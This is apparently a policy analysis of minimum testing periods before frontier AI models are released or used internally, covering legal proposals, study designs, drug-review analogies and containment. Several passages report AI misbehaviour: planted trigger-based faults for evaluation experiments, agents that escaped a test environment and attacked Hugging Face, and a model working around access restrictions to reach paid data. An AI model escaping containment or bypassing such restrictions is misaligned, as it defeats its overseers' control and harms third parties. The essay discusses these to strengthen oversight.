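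Researchers could run an experiment on testing time without a frontier developer's permission. One group could take a model with downloadable weights and train ten hidden faults into it. For example, the model might insert a security hole into a program whenever a certain customer's name appears. Separate evaluators would then search for the faults through an ordinary connection, without seeing the weights, as outside testers often must. A second, slower project would be to create a register of planned releases.

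| | Experiment | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One fault and one team searching for it | One planned release |
| Comparison | Teams with 5 or 20 working days, by coin toss | Consecutive releases by one developer with similar jumps in capability |
| Recorded in advance | The faults, each team's experience and the analysis | Planned launch date, the time evaluators say they need and the developer's estimate of danger |
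| Main outcome | Share of faults found | Share of a fixed set of safety tests that the released model fails |

An experiment comparing five days of testing with twenty could be small. If teams found 40% of the faults in five days and 70% in twenty, detecting the difference would take about 40 independent searches in each group, each for one fault. Ten searches by the same team would be correlated, because a skilled team finds more faults of every kind. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 75 searches, or eight teams, in each group. With three people per team, the sixteen teams would need 600 person-days of testing, a little under three years of work for one person.

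The organisers should pair teams of similar experience before tossing the coin, since 16 teams are too few for chance to balance their skill. They should also record the day a team finds each fault. A third group, with 12 people working for five days, would show whether extra staff can replace extra time, but it would need another 96 evaluators.

Before any team starts, the organisers should publish their predictions, the number of teams and the exact analysis they will run, and give a sealed list of the faults to someone outside the project. Otherwise, with ten faults and several kinds of team, they could almost always find some comparison in which longer testing did better.

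If the two groups found about the same share of faults, or if the 20-day teams made nearly all their finds in the first week, that would count against the idea that hurried testing misses more. The comparison between the groups would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, enough to rule out the 30-point gain but not a 10-point one. Neither result would settle the question for natural faults, which may be harder to find than planted ones, or for evaluators who don't know there is anything to find.

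For each release, the register would record the shortfall in each evaluator's testing time, the gain in benchmark scores over the previous model, the number of users, the type of product and the date of the last change. An outside team would run the fixed safety tests on the released version a month after launch. The register would also track safety actions and documented injuries for a year, but these would be too few for the main analysis.

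If models with larger shortfalls did no worse on those tests after adjustment, the deadline hypothesis would lose support, provided that the study was large enough to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers should also register an outcome that safety testing cannot affect, such as the number of service outages in the first month. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends such negative controls for detecting unrecorded confounders. If hurried releases had more outages as well as more safety failures, the likely cause would be that the whole launch was rushed. Adding two weeks of safety testing to such a launch might prevent far fewer safety failures than the raw comparison suggests.

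## Setting a minimum evaluation period

A minimum evaluation period is a fixed time that a developer must spend testing a model before releasing it or before using it internally. Nobody has measured how much harm an extra week of testing prevents, so any number of days is partly a guess. Governments, companies and researchers have still started to specify periods, ranging from 10 to 90 days.

### Existing rules and proposals

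The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to assess their models but set no minimum evaluation period. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from a group that forecasts AI progress, summarises these laws. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations and risk assessments for models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. These laws are binding, but a developer could test a model for only three days and still meet their deadlines.

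The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, comes closest to setting an official minimum. Signatories promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. According to an appendix quoted by miclchen, 20 business days or more would be appropriate for most of the code's "systemic risks" and for most ways of testing a model.

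That wording makes the figure a benchmark, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and the sentence doesn't forbid a launch on day 19. A signatory that gave its evaluators three days would have to explain why that was enough, which a company outside the code doesn't have to do. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, has a similar sentence, but that one applies to substantially novel systems and describes 20 business days as "often necessary".

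The American figure, 30 days, is a maximum. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a developer need not wait the full 30 days and may launch even if the government's testers haven't finished.

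Earlier drafts of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure therefore looks like a compromise, and neither article links it to how long it takes to test a model's hacking ability.

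OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Officials completed the detailed framework in August, but on 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how many days the agencies expect or what happens if a developer offers fewer.

Congress has bills on frontier AI but has not set a minimum evaluation period. Two members, Trahan and Obernolte, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as a federal version of the California and New York laws. The main elements he lists are published safety policies, model reports, and reporting of incidents and of risks from internal use. They do not include a fixed testing time.

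In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a federal law that would include testing, audits and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days and may lengthen the wait later.

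Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Under this proposal, a legislature would set a waiting period, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90, during which staff could use the model only for safety testing.

| Rule or proposal | Time | In working days | What the time applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
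| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days | 20 | Most evaluations | Voluntary to sign; a benchmark |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days | At most 22 | Government access before release to trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | 10 | Use in research on future models | The company's own commitment |
| Amodei's recommendation | 60 to 90 days | 42 to 65 | Use in research on future models | Proposal |
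| Wang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 6 to 8, rising to about 65 | All internal use except safety testing | Proposal |

### Which models the rule covers

A rule can select models by the computing power used in training, as the AI Act does. Officials can check this before anyone tests the model, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can also make a model much more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time on each answer.

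The American order selects models by hacking ability. Agencies run classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". This measures danger more directly, but it leaves out a model that is poor at hacking and good at helping to design pathogens. Agencies also have to do some testing before anyone knows whether the testing rule applies.

Wang's rule would cover a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt, so that the rule doesn't apply to harmless ones. A developer that wrongly declared its model exempt would face a penalty.

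Comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait prevents a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. Suppose a gain of five points on some index triggers a new wait, and the last model to complete its wait scored 100. The developer then produces versions that score 103, 104 and 106. Each version gains three points or fewer over the one before it, but the rule covers the last because it scores six points above 100. The index itself is the weak point, because a small change could greatly increase one dangerous ability while barely raising the overall score.

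### Which checkpoint starts the clock

The evaluation period could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint that resembles the released model closely enough. Starting early delays the developer least, because the period overlaps with training, but evaluators may then test a version that nobody will use. METR's snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 was at least 32 working days old at launch. If the period had started with that snapshot, Anthropic would have met any minimum of up to 32 working days, however much the model had changed since.

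Starting the period at the final checkpoint avoids this problem but means that repairs can delay release. If testers find a fault on day 18 and the developer retrains the model to fix it, a strict rule restarts the period. To avoid the delay, a developer might judge the fault too minor to fix.

Wang proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and that the checkpoint's minimum evaluation period start at the filing. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so a developer can't test one version and quietly release another. However, the hash doesn't show whether a change matters. To learn that, someone has to run the same tests on both versions.

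A fingerprint of the weights also stays the same when a developer changes only the software around the model, as in the July 2025 update that made Grok praise Hitler. Developers should therefore file fingerprints of the model's standing instructions and safety filters too.

### How many days

A low minimum would affect few evaluations. Wang's starting figure of ten calendar days includes six to eight working days. That would have given AISI more time with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had for three working days, but not METR, which had ten working days with Mythos 5.1.

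Twenty working days is the most defensible of the current figures because it gives evaluators time to build tests for a particular model, though the figure rests on expert judgement. The case for a longer period depends on the danger being tested for. Wang expects the period to grow because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together, a task runs for weeks or a model remembers earlier sessions. Even a larger team can't observe a three-week task in ten days.

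A single minimum period for all models would be too long for small updates and too short for large upgrades. A rule could require five working days for a model that scores within a few points of its predecessor, 20 for a clearly more capable model and 40 for one that may cross a new danger threshold. The size of the capability gain would then be disputed, so someone other than the developer should estimate it.

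The wait could also end when the developer meets a condition. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A condition gives the developer a reason to do the work quickly, whereas a fixed wait ends on the same day however fast the developer works. But a company that sets its own condition can also decide that it has met it. A minimum time combined with a condition that an outsider checks would address both weaknesses.

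### What has to wait

Most existing rules deal with public release. AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release alone may do harm. Staff at AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. If such a model has bad goals, it could pass them on to its successor, and tests before the successor's public release might come too late. Delay also widens the gap between the models the companies use and those the public can use. Anthropic's staff had the first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, and about four months later the general public still couldn't use it. During such a delay, outside researchers can't study the model and the rest of society can't prepare for it.

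The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, because criminals can't use an unreleased model. Waiting before public release protects against misuse by customers, while waiting before internal use protects against a model that misbehaves inside the company or helps to build a dangerous successor. The choice between them therefore depends on which danger matters more. The author favours delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use, and is "far from confident" about the overall balance.

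Another proposal, from Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, is that companies should use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This would close the gap, but each day before release would hurt the company more, since it would lose research speed as well as customers. In Carpenter and Grimmer's terms, the rule would raise the bonus for finishing early. Without a minimum evaluation period before public release, it could lead companies to rush testing even more.

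Wang lets a developer continue training a checkpoint during its minimum evaluation period. A stricter rule would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint, but Wang decided against this for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted their work. They would also keep inventing better training methods during the halt, so the next model could be a much bigger jump than usual.

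Anthropic's 14-day wait blocks much less than Wang's rule would. During the wait, the company can't use the new model for research on future models, but the commitment as reported doesn't cover other internal work. Its main purpose is also different. Amodei wants to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on the next one, and testing during the wait is an additional benefit.

### Who checks

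An auditor who holds a fingerprint of a model's weights can confirm which weights the developer filed, but not what staff did with them. The developer could file one checkpoint and use another internally. To enforce a wait on internal use, the auditor would also need records from the developer's servers showing which models ran, when and for whom.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation addresses this by requiring developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system of ratings and assignments would limit which evaluators they could choose, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under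 the current American order, however, a government tester who finds a serious danger on day 29 can only ask the developer to wait.

A government can sometimes get a developer to limit a release just by asking. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no rule required it. But when a request is informal, neither the developer nor the public can know in advance how long a delay will last or what would end it.

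A dispute over Britain's AISI showed that politics can also remove an evaluator. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. If a developer complied, AISI had no time to test its models before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could then share models with AISI again, but the report mentioned no requirement to do so.

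The request probably doesn't explain why AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1. That model came out on 1 September, so any testing would have taken place in August, and AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later. Reuters didn't name any model that the request affected.

A rule that sets a minimum evaluation period should name a substitute for each evaluator. If a government withdraws its permission, or an evaluator has no staff free, the substitute takes over and the period starts when the substitute gets access. Otherwise a developer could complete a 20-day period without any outsider evaluating the model.

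### What counts as an emergency

If a released model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained, but not yet tested, a version that could counter it, a long wait would prolong the harm. Wang's proposal lets the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint to respond to one specific incident. The standards body or legislature then confirms or cancels the approval within a set time.

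Developers can address many urgent problems without an exception to the minimum evaluation period. They can restore the previous version, which has already completed the period, switch off a feature, or withdraw the model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model sycophantic. The exception is for problems that only new weights can fix.

The rule should state that a rival's launch doesn't qualify. It should also end the approval when the incident ends, because a company that has started using a model will find reasons to keep using it.

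### The FDA's longer clock

The United States tried giving reviewers more time in 2012, when it lengthened the FDA's deadlines for new drugs. The agency already took 60 days after each submission to decide whether an application was complete enough to review. In 2012 it began counting its deadlines for new drugs from the end of those 60 days instead of from submission. This moved the deadline for a standard drug from 10 to 12 months after submission, and the deadline for a priority drug from 6 to 8 months.

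The change is an imperfect test of whether more time makes approvals safer. The FDA also added meetings with companies in the middle and near the end of each review, so any improvement could have come from better communication. And Carpenter's and Downing's studies of near-deadline drugs cover only earlier approvals, so they can't show whether the excess of safety problems shrank after the change.

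A later deadline allows a longer review but, unlike a minimum period, doesn't require one. An FDA reviewer could still approve a drug in month five. A later deadline also keeps the reward for being on time. A minimum period removes the reward for finishing before the period ends, though the reward for launching returns the next day.

### How a minimum can fail

Developers will probably launch as soon as the minimum period ends. The FDA's approvals bunched before its deadlines, and AI releases could similarly bunch just after the minimum. If the minimum is ten days, a company that used to allow 15 may start to treat ten as the proper amount. Evaluators could then have less time than before and still face a fixed launch date. This effect would be weaker if evaluators could ask for more days and the developer had to publish its reply.

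A company could also use up much of the minimum period before testing starts, for example by filing the fingerprint and then spending a week preparing accounts, which would leave the evaluators three days to work. The period should include only days when outsiders have working access to the model, and should pause during an outage or when a bug makes the results useless. Under this rule, METR's time with the faulty checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have counted.

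Frequent checkpoints can reduce the testing each version gets. If a company files a new checkpoint every five days and each must wait 30 days, six versions will be waiting at a time. A single team that divides its time equally can then give each one only five days' work. The team would do better to test one version thoroughly and run a short comparison on the others.

Rivals not covered by the rule may gain ground while a company waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing model of AI progress to calculate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that waiting 14 days before using each new AI model in research would cause a 37-day delay, and waiting 60 days would cause a 126-day delay. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait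 applies to several generations of models. But they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

These figures depend on many assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so the ratio between them is more useful than the exact number of days. They also help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days over the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended for everyone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the estimates hold for a company acting alone, it could lose its lead by waiting 60 days, but probably not by waiting 14.

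Amodei believes that other companies copy good practices once job candidates and customers ask for them. Some of Anthropic's competitors seem open to slowing down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that voluntary slowdowns should become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and that he supported making companies' safety policies mandatory. But a company can hope for slowdowns without slowing down itself, and a shared legal minimum would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down first.

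Waiting also delays the benefits of a new model. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan warned that holding back the best AI tools for several weeks would "probably be bad for American innovation". Some of the delayed benefits would be safety improvements. Suppose an old model contributes to four serious injuries a week and its successor would halve that number. Delaying the successor by four weeks would then allow eight additional injuries. If testing during those weeks had a one-in-ten chance of finding a danger that would otherwise injure 100 people, it would prevent ten injuries on average, two more than the delay allowed. With the same chance of finding the danger, a five-week delay would allow as many injuries as it prevented.

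A delay can still give a company time to improve its security, though. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reported that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. But Anthropic chose to do this work, and a waiting period alone would not have required it.

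### Harm while the clock runs

A model can do damage before its release, and even before staff start using it for ordinary work. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that just storing a powerful model's weights is a risk, because somebody could steal them. In the worst public example so far, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

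A minimum evaluation period would not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped from a safety test and every version of the rule allows such testing during the wait. A longer period could add to the danger, because a model that nobody yet understands would spend more hours attempting dangerous tasks. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does, as on the model itself.

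OpenAI's response, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, was mostly about those controls. It describes work on securing its research environments, monitoring the models' reasoning and improving alignment. Containment therefore has to be in place before a waiting period starts. Someone outside the team should first confirm that the test systems have no route to the internet, that monitoring covers every run and that a named person can shut the test down at any hour.

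### A timetable for one model

The hypothetical timetable below is for a model clearly more capable than its predecessor. It assumes a rule that gives outside evaluators 20 working days of access, including at least five full days after any repair to the safeguards. The evaluators then have five working days to write their reports, and the developer has three to read them. Until then, nobody may use the model except for safety testing.

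| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| By Friday 2 April | The auditor checks containment. Two outside evaluators file their test plans and say how long each test needs. Each has a named substitute. |
| Monday 5 April | The developer files fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters. Both evaluators get access, and the clock starts. |
| 5 to 16 April | The evaluators run existing tests, work on elicitation and begin a trial with biologists. |
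| Monday 19 April | The evaluators list unfinished tests and may ask for up to ten more working days. The developer must answer in writing. |
| Thursday 22 April | The developer repairs a filter that the testers got past, and files its new fingerprint. |
| 23 to 30 April | The evaluators have six working days to test the repaired filter and finish the rest. |
| Friday 7 May | The evaluators deliver their reports. |
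| Wednesday 12 May | The developer may release the model to staff and the public if the results allow it. |

The whole process takes 37 days. A company whose releases were 69 days apart, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 were, would spend more than half of that time waiting, although it could continue training. Staff and customers get the model on the same day, which avoids the growing gap between staff and customer access, a concern raised in AI Futures Notes.

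If the filter repair slipped to Wednesday 28 April, the five full days of retesting would end on 5 May and the earliest release would move to 17 May. If the repair changed the weights, and the same tests did not give similar results on the old and new versions, the evaluators would need another 20 working days and the launch would slip into June.

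## Protecting evaluations without a fixed waiting period

A fixed waiting period gives every model the same number of days, whatever is wrong with its testing. Tests can fall short because managers decide in a hurry, evaluators have too much work, testing starts only when a launch is near, or a rival is about to release something. Each cause has its own remedies, and some add no delay when testing goes well.

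### Finish the tests, then choose the date

Under a completion rule, a developer would list the necessary tests before anyone sees a result, and release the model only when evaluators have finished them. The developer would write the list when it has a first representative checkpoint and file it with someone outside the company. It could add tests later but would need that person's agreement to drop one. The testing time would depend on the model, and might range from four days for an easy one to forty for a puzzling one.

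A completion rule would hold up a launch until its tests were finished, whereas an unfinished search at the Patent Office favoured granting the patent. The patent evidence shows only that the default for unfinished work matters. Nobody has tried a completion rule on AI releases in a way that would show whether it works.

A list of tests can leave out the one that matters. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, would have passed because OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery. Evaluators can also finish every test and still not know the answer, as METR did with the 38 hard tasks it gave Claude Mythos 5. The list should therefore consist of questions, each with the result that would answer it. For example, "Can this model help a biology graduate make a known pathogen?" would stay open until the evaluators could answer it, or the developer assumed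 the answer was yes and added the matching safeguards.

A company in a hurry will also be tempted to write a short list, so outside evaluators should be able to add to it.

Listing the evaluations in advance may be hard for the most capable models. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It relies instead on a reasoned argument that the risk is low. Such an argument can use evidence that nobody planned to collect, but it has no obvious end point, so a company might accept it as good enough because the launch date has arrived.

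A model can also complete its tests without passing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes "release gates", where a regulator unsatisfied with the results could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

### Who can say no

A completion rule gives little protection if the manager who promised the launch also decides when the list is complete. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and the release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

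Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these veto points among the most important parts of the policy, but calls the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, so the chief executive's decision is only partly independent of the product team.

OpenAI has gone further, at least in its written policies. In September 2024 it gave a board committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability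 levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

Someone with the power to delay a release needs to hear testers' warnings to use it well. OpenAI's board committee already existed when the company released the flattering update despite its testers' unease, and it isn't public whether the committee knew about their concerns. Testers should be able to send objections directly to whoever can stop the launch. A committee might never delay a release because the company is careful, or because warnings don't reach it, so a developer could also publish each year how many people asked for a delay and how many got one.

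### More testers and fewer launches at once

Carpenter and colleagues favored hiring more FDA reviewers over setting deadlines for them. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and other co-authors had found that new staff shortened drug reviews, whether company fees or taxes paid for the staff. If that is right, an agency can work faster without giving anyone a reason to approve a doubtful drug to meet a ten-month deadline. The patent evidence supports the same conclusion.

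If developers released 24 important models a year and one team needed 20 working days to evaluate each, the work would take 480 team-days. A year has about 250 working days, so two teams could just manage if the launches were evenly spaced. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all announced new models or updates in the same week of September 2026. Testing one model or update from each company at the same time would take four teams, which would then be busy for less than half the year. They could design new tests the rest of the time, but the extra teams would need funding and couldn't make up for a late repair.

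The other way to deal with a pile-up is to spread it out. Cohen and colleagues, who found the surge of drug approvals in December, suggest that an agency could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Based on their figures, this would probably do little in the United States, where December had about 15.1% of approvals. The other months averaged 7.7%, so the limit would be 15.4%, which a typical December would not reach. In the other countries they studied, December had 21.1% of approvals, and the limit would postpone about a third of that month's approvals.

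A monthly limit makes no sense for an AI company with six releases a year, but it makes more sense for evaluators, who could take on only as many models as they have teams. Developers would book a slot in confidence, months ahead, and a company whose preferred week was full would have to find another evaluator or wait. A drawback is that the evaluator would know every company's launch plans and have to keep them secret from the others.

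Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank", in which drugs approved in a year-end rush would get one more review in early January before going on sale. An AI model could get a second review whenever an evaluator had over five working days less than it requested, or the safeguards changed in the last week. A different team should do this review, since people are usually reluctant to find fault with their own work. The developer should also delay the wider release until that team has finished, because once millions of customers have the model, the second team will be under at least as much pressure as the first. Cohen and colleagues did not test either proposal and describe both as imperfect.

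### Testing that doesn't wait for a launch

Developers can avoid some of the last-minute rush by testing throughout training. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. Developers who follow such a schedule finish these tests long before they schedule a launch. The tests can miss abilities that appear in the last weeks of training, so they work best as an early warning, with a shorter comparison on the final version.

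Outsiders can also take part. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They don't need to spend the first days of a testing window getting an account to work. But they may grow close to the people they are checking.

Anthropic has also separated part of its risk assessment from its launches by promising a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases anything. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models in certain fields. The August 2026 report discussed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, one of which staff used heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's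 systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low".

A regular report can expose faults that no launch test would look for. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter against biological weapons affected 133 million exchanges with contractors. A test of a new model would probably have missed the gap, because it was in how the company handled contractors' work.

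People also rush to meet the deadlines of a fixed calendar, as the December drug approvals show, but a company loses few customers when a risk report is a week late. The wait between reports is a larger problem. Each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months later. A model that staff start using just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in one.

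Anthropic has two rules to shorten that gap. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which again ties the work to a launch. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, though the company also reviews models before internal use.

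Anthropic also asks external reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its reviews of the August report in October and November, so careful reviews may take longer. The policy requires external review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and when its redactions hide important evidence. The trust can request a review at other times.

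### Problems that only appear in use

Some dangers are too rare, or depend too much on how people use a model, for a few weeks of testing to find. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model to a small group first. The rare fault in the earlier example caused serious harm about five times a day, so with a full release it would cause about 35 more cases during a week-long repair.

If only 1% of users have the model, the first case comes after 20 days on average, and the expected number of further cases during the repair is 0.35. But the first stage has to last long enough to reveal the fault. One week at 1% gives only a 30% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance takes 60 days. A company that widens its release after a week without a case has learned little about faults this rare.

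The early users must also resemble the later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, which is a sensible way to find problems with hacking but won't show much about how the model treats lonely teenagers. Someone also has to measure more than whether users like the model. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a trial with real users because they liked it.

Monitoring can replace some testing because it shortens the time to a repair. In the example, cutting the repair time from seven days to one reduces further cases from 35 to five. A pre-release test would have to catch six of every seven such faults to do as much good. For faults like this, money spent on monitoring may well prevent more harm than another week of tests.

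The calculation works because the harm builds up steadily and stops when the developer acts, but it fails when most of the harm comes from a single event. If a model gives someone the missing step for making a pathogen, that person still has the information after the developer withdraws the model an hour later. Withdrawal also can't recover model files that people have downloaded, or undo a model's contribution to training its successor. Developers have to test for these dangers before release and before internal use, since monitoring can at best detect the harm when it is too late to prevent it.

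Retesting after launch lets evaluators run the tests they had to drop to meet the deadline. By then, users will also have discovered new ways of getting more out of the model. OpenAI's later tests of the August 2025 version of GPT-5 showed how much retesting can reveal. The developer should decide beforehand which results would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model, because the model will already have customers when it is retested.

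Incident reports let other developers and governments learn from one company's failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish such accounts between system cards and risk reports. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites and notified each agency. However, voluntary reporting depends on a company's willingness to look bad, and the companies that search hardest will have the most incidents to report.

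### Agreements between rivals

None of this removes the competitive pressure to release quickly. Requiring every developer to test to the same standard would reduce that pressure, because careful developers would lose fewer customers to careless ones.

The closest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, but the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project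 optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can check whether a company followed its own test plan, but a company with a weak plan would still pass.

A direct agreement to hold back launches could break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly delay a product are keeping it from their customers. Safety is a weak defence, because AI companies would have to make an argument close to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A society of professional engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would tempt engineers into inferior work and endanger the public. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

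Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the controls. AI companies that met to discuss safety could likewise agree to skip an expensive safeguard, or set a standard that only they could afford.

Developers run less legal risk if they agree on how to test but choose their own launch dates. Congress could also exempt a narrow safety agreement or pass a common rule. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect the companies. Belfield suggests enforcing a common rule by allowing developers to buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply. Rivals in countries outside the scheme could still gain ground.

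### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safety requirements if others do less. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

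Anthropic's current policy promises less than its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Instead, it promises that if it has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

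Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. These arguments have some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and it is better to know in advance that the company would break it.

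Still, the conditional promise gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when testing is most likely to suffer. Two companies with such clauses can also free each other from their promises, since one company's launch with weak safeguards gives the other an excuse to weaken its own. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory game tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices. OpenAI's clause has the better trigger, because a rival must actually have released something. Anthropic's depends on what the company believes about its lead, and it may be too pessimistic, as the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed were about theirs.

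### What California makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it further after industry lobbying.

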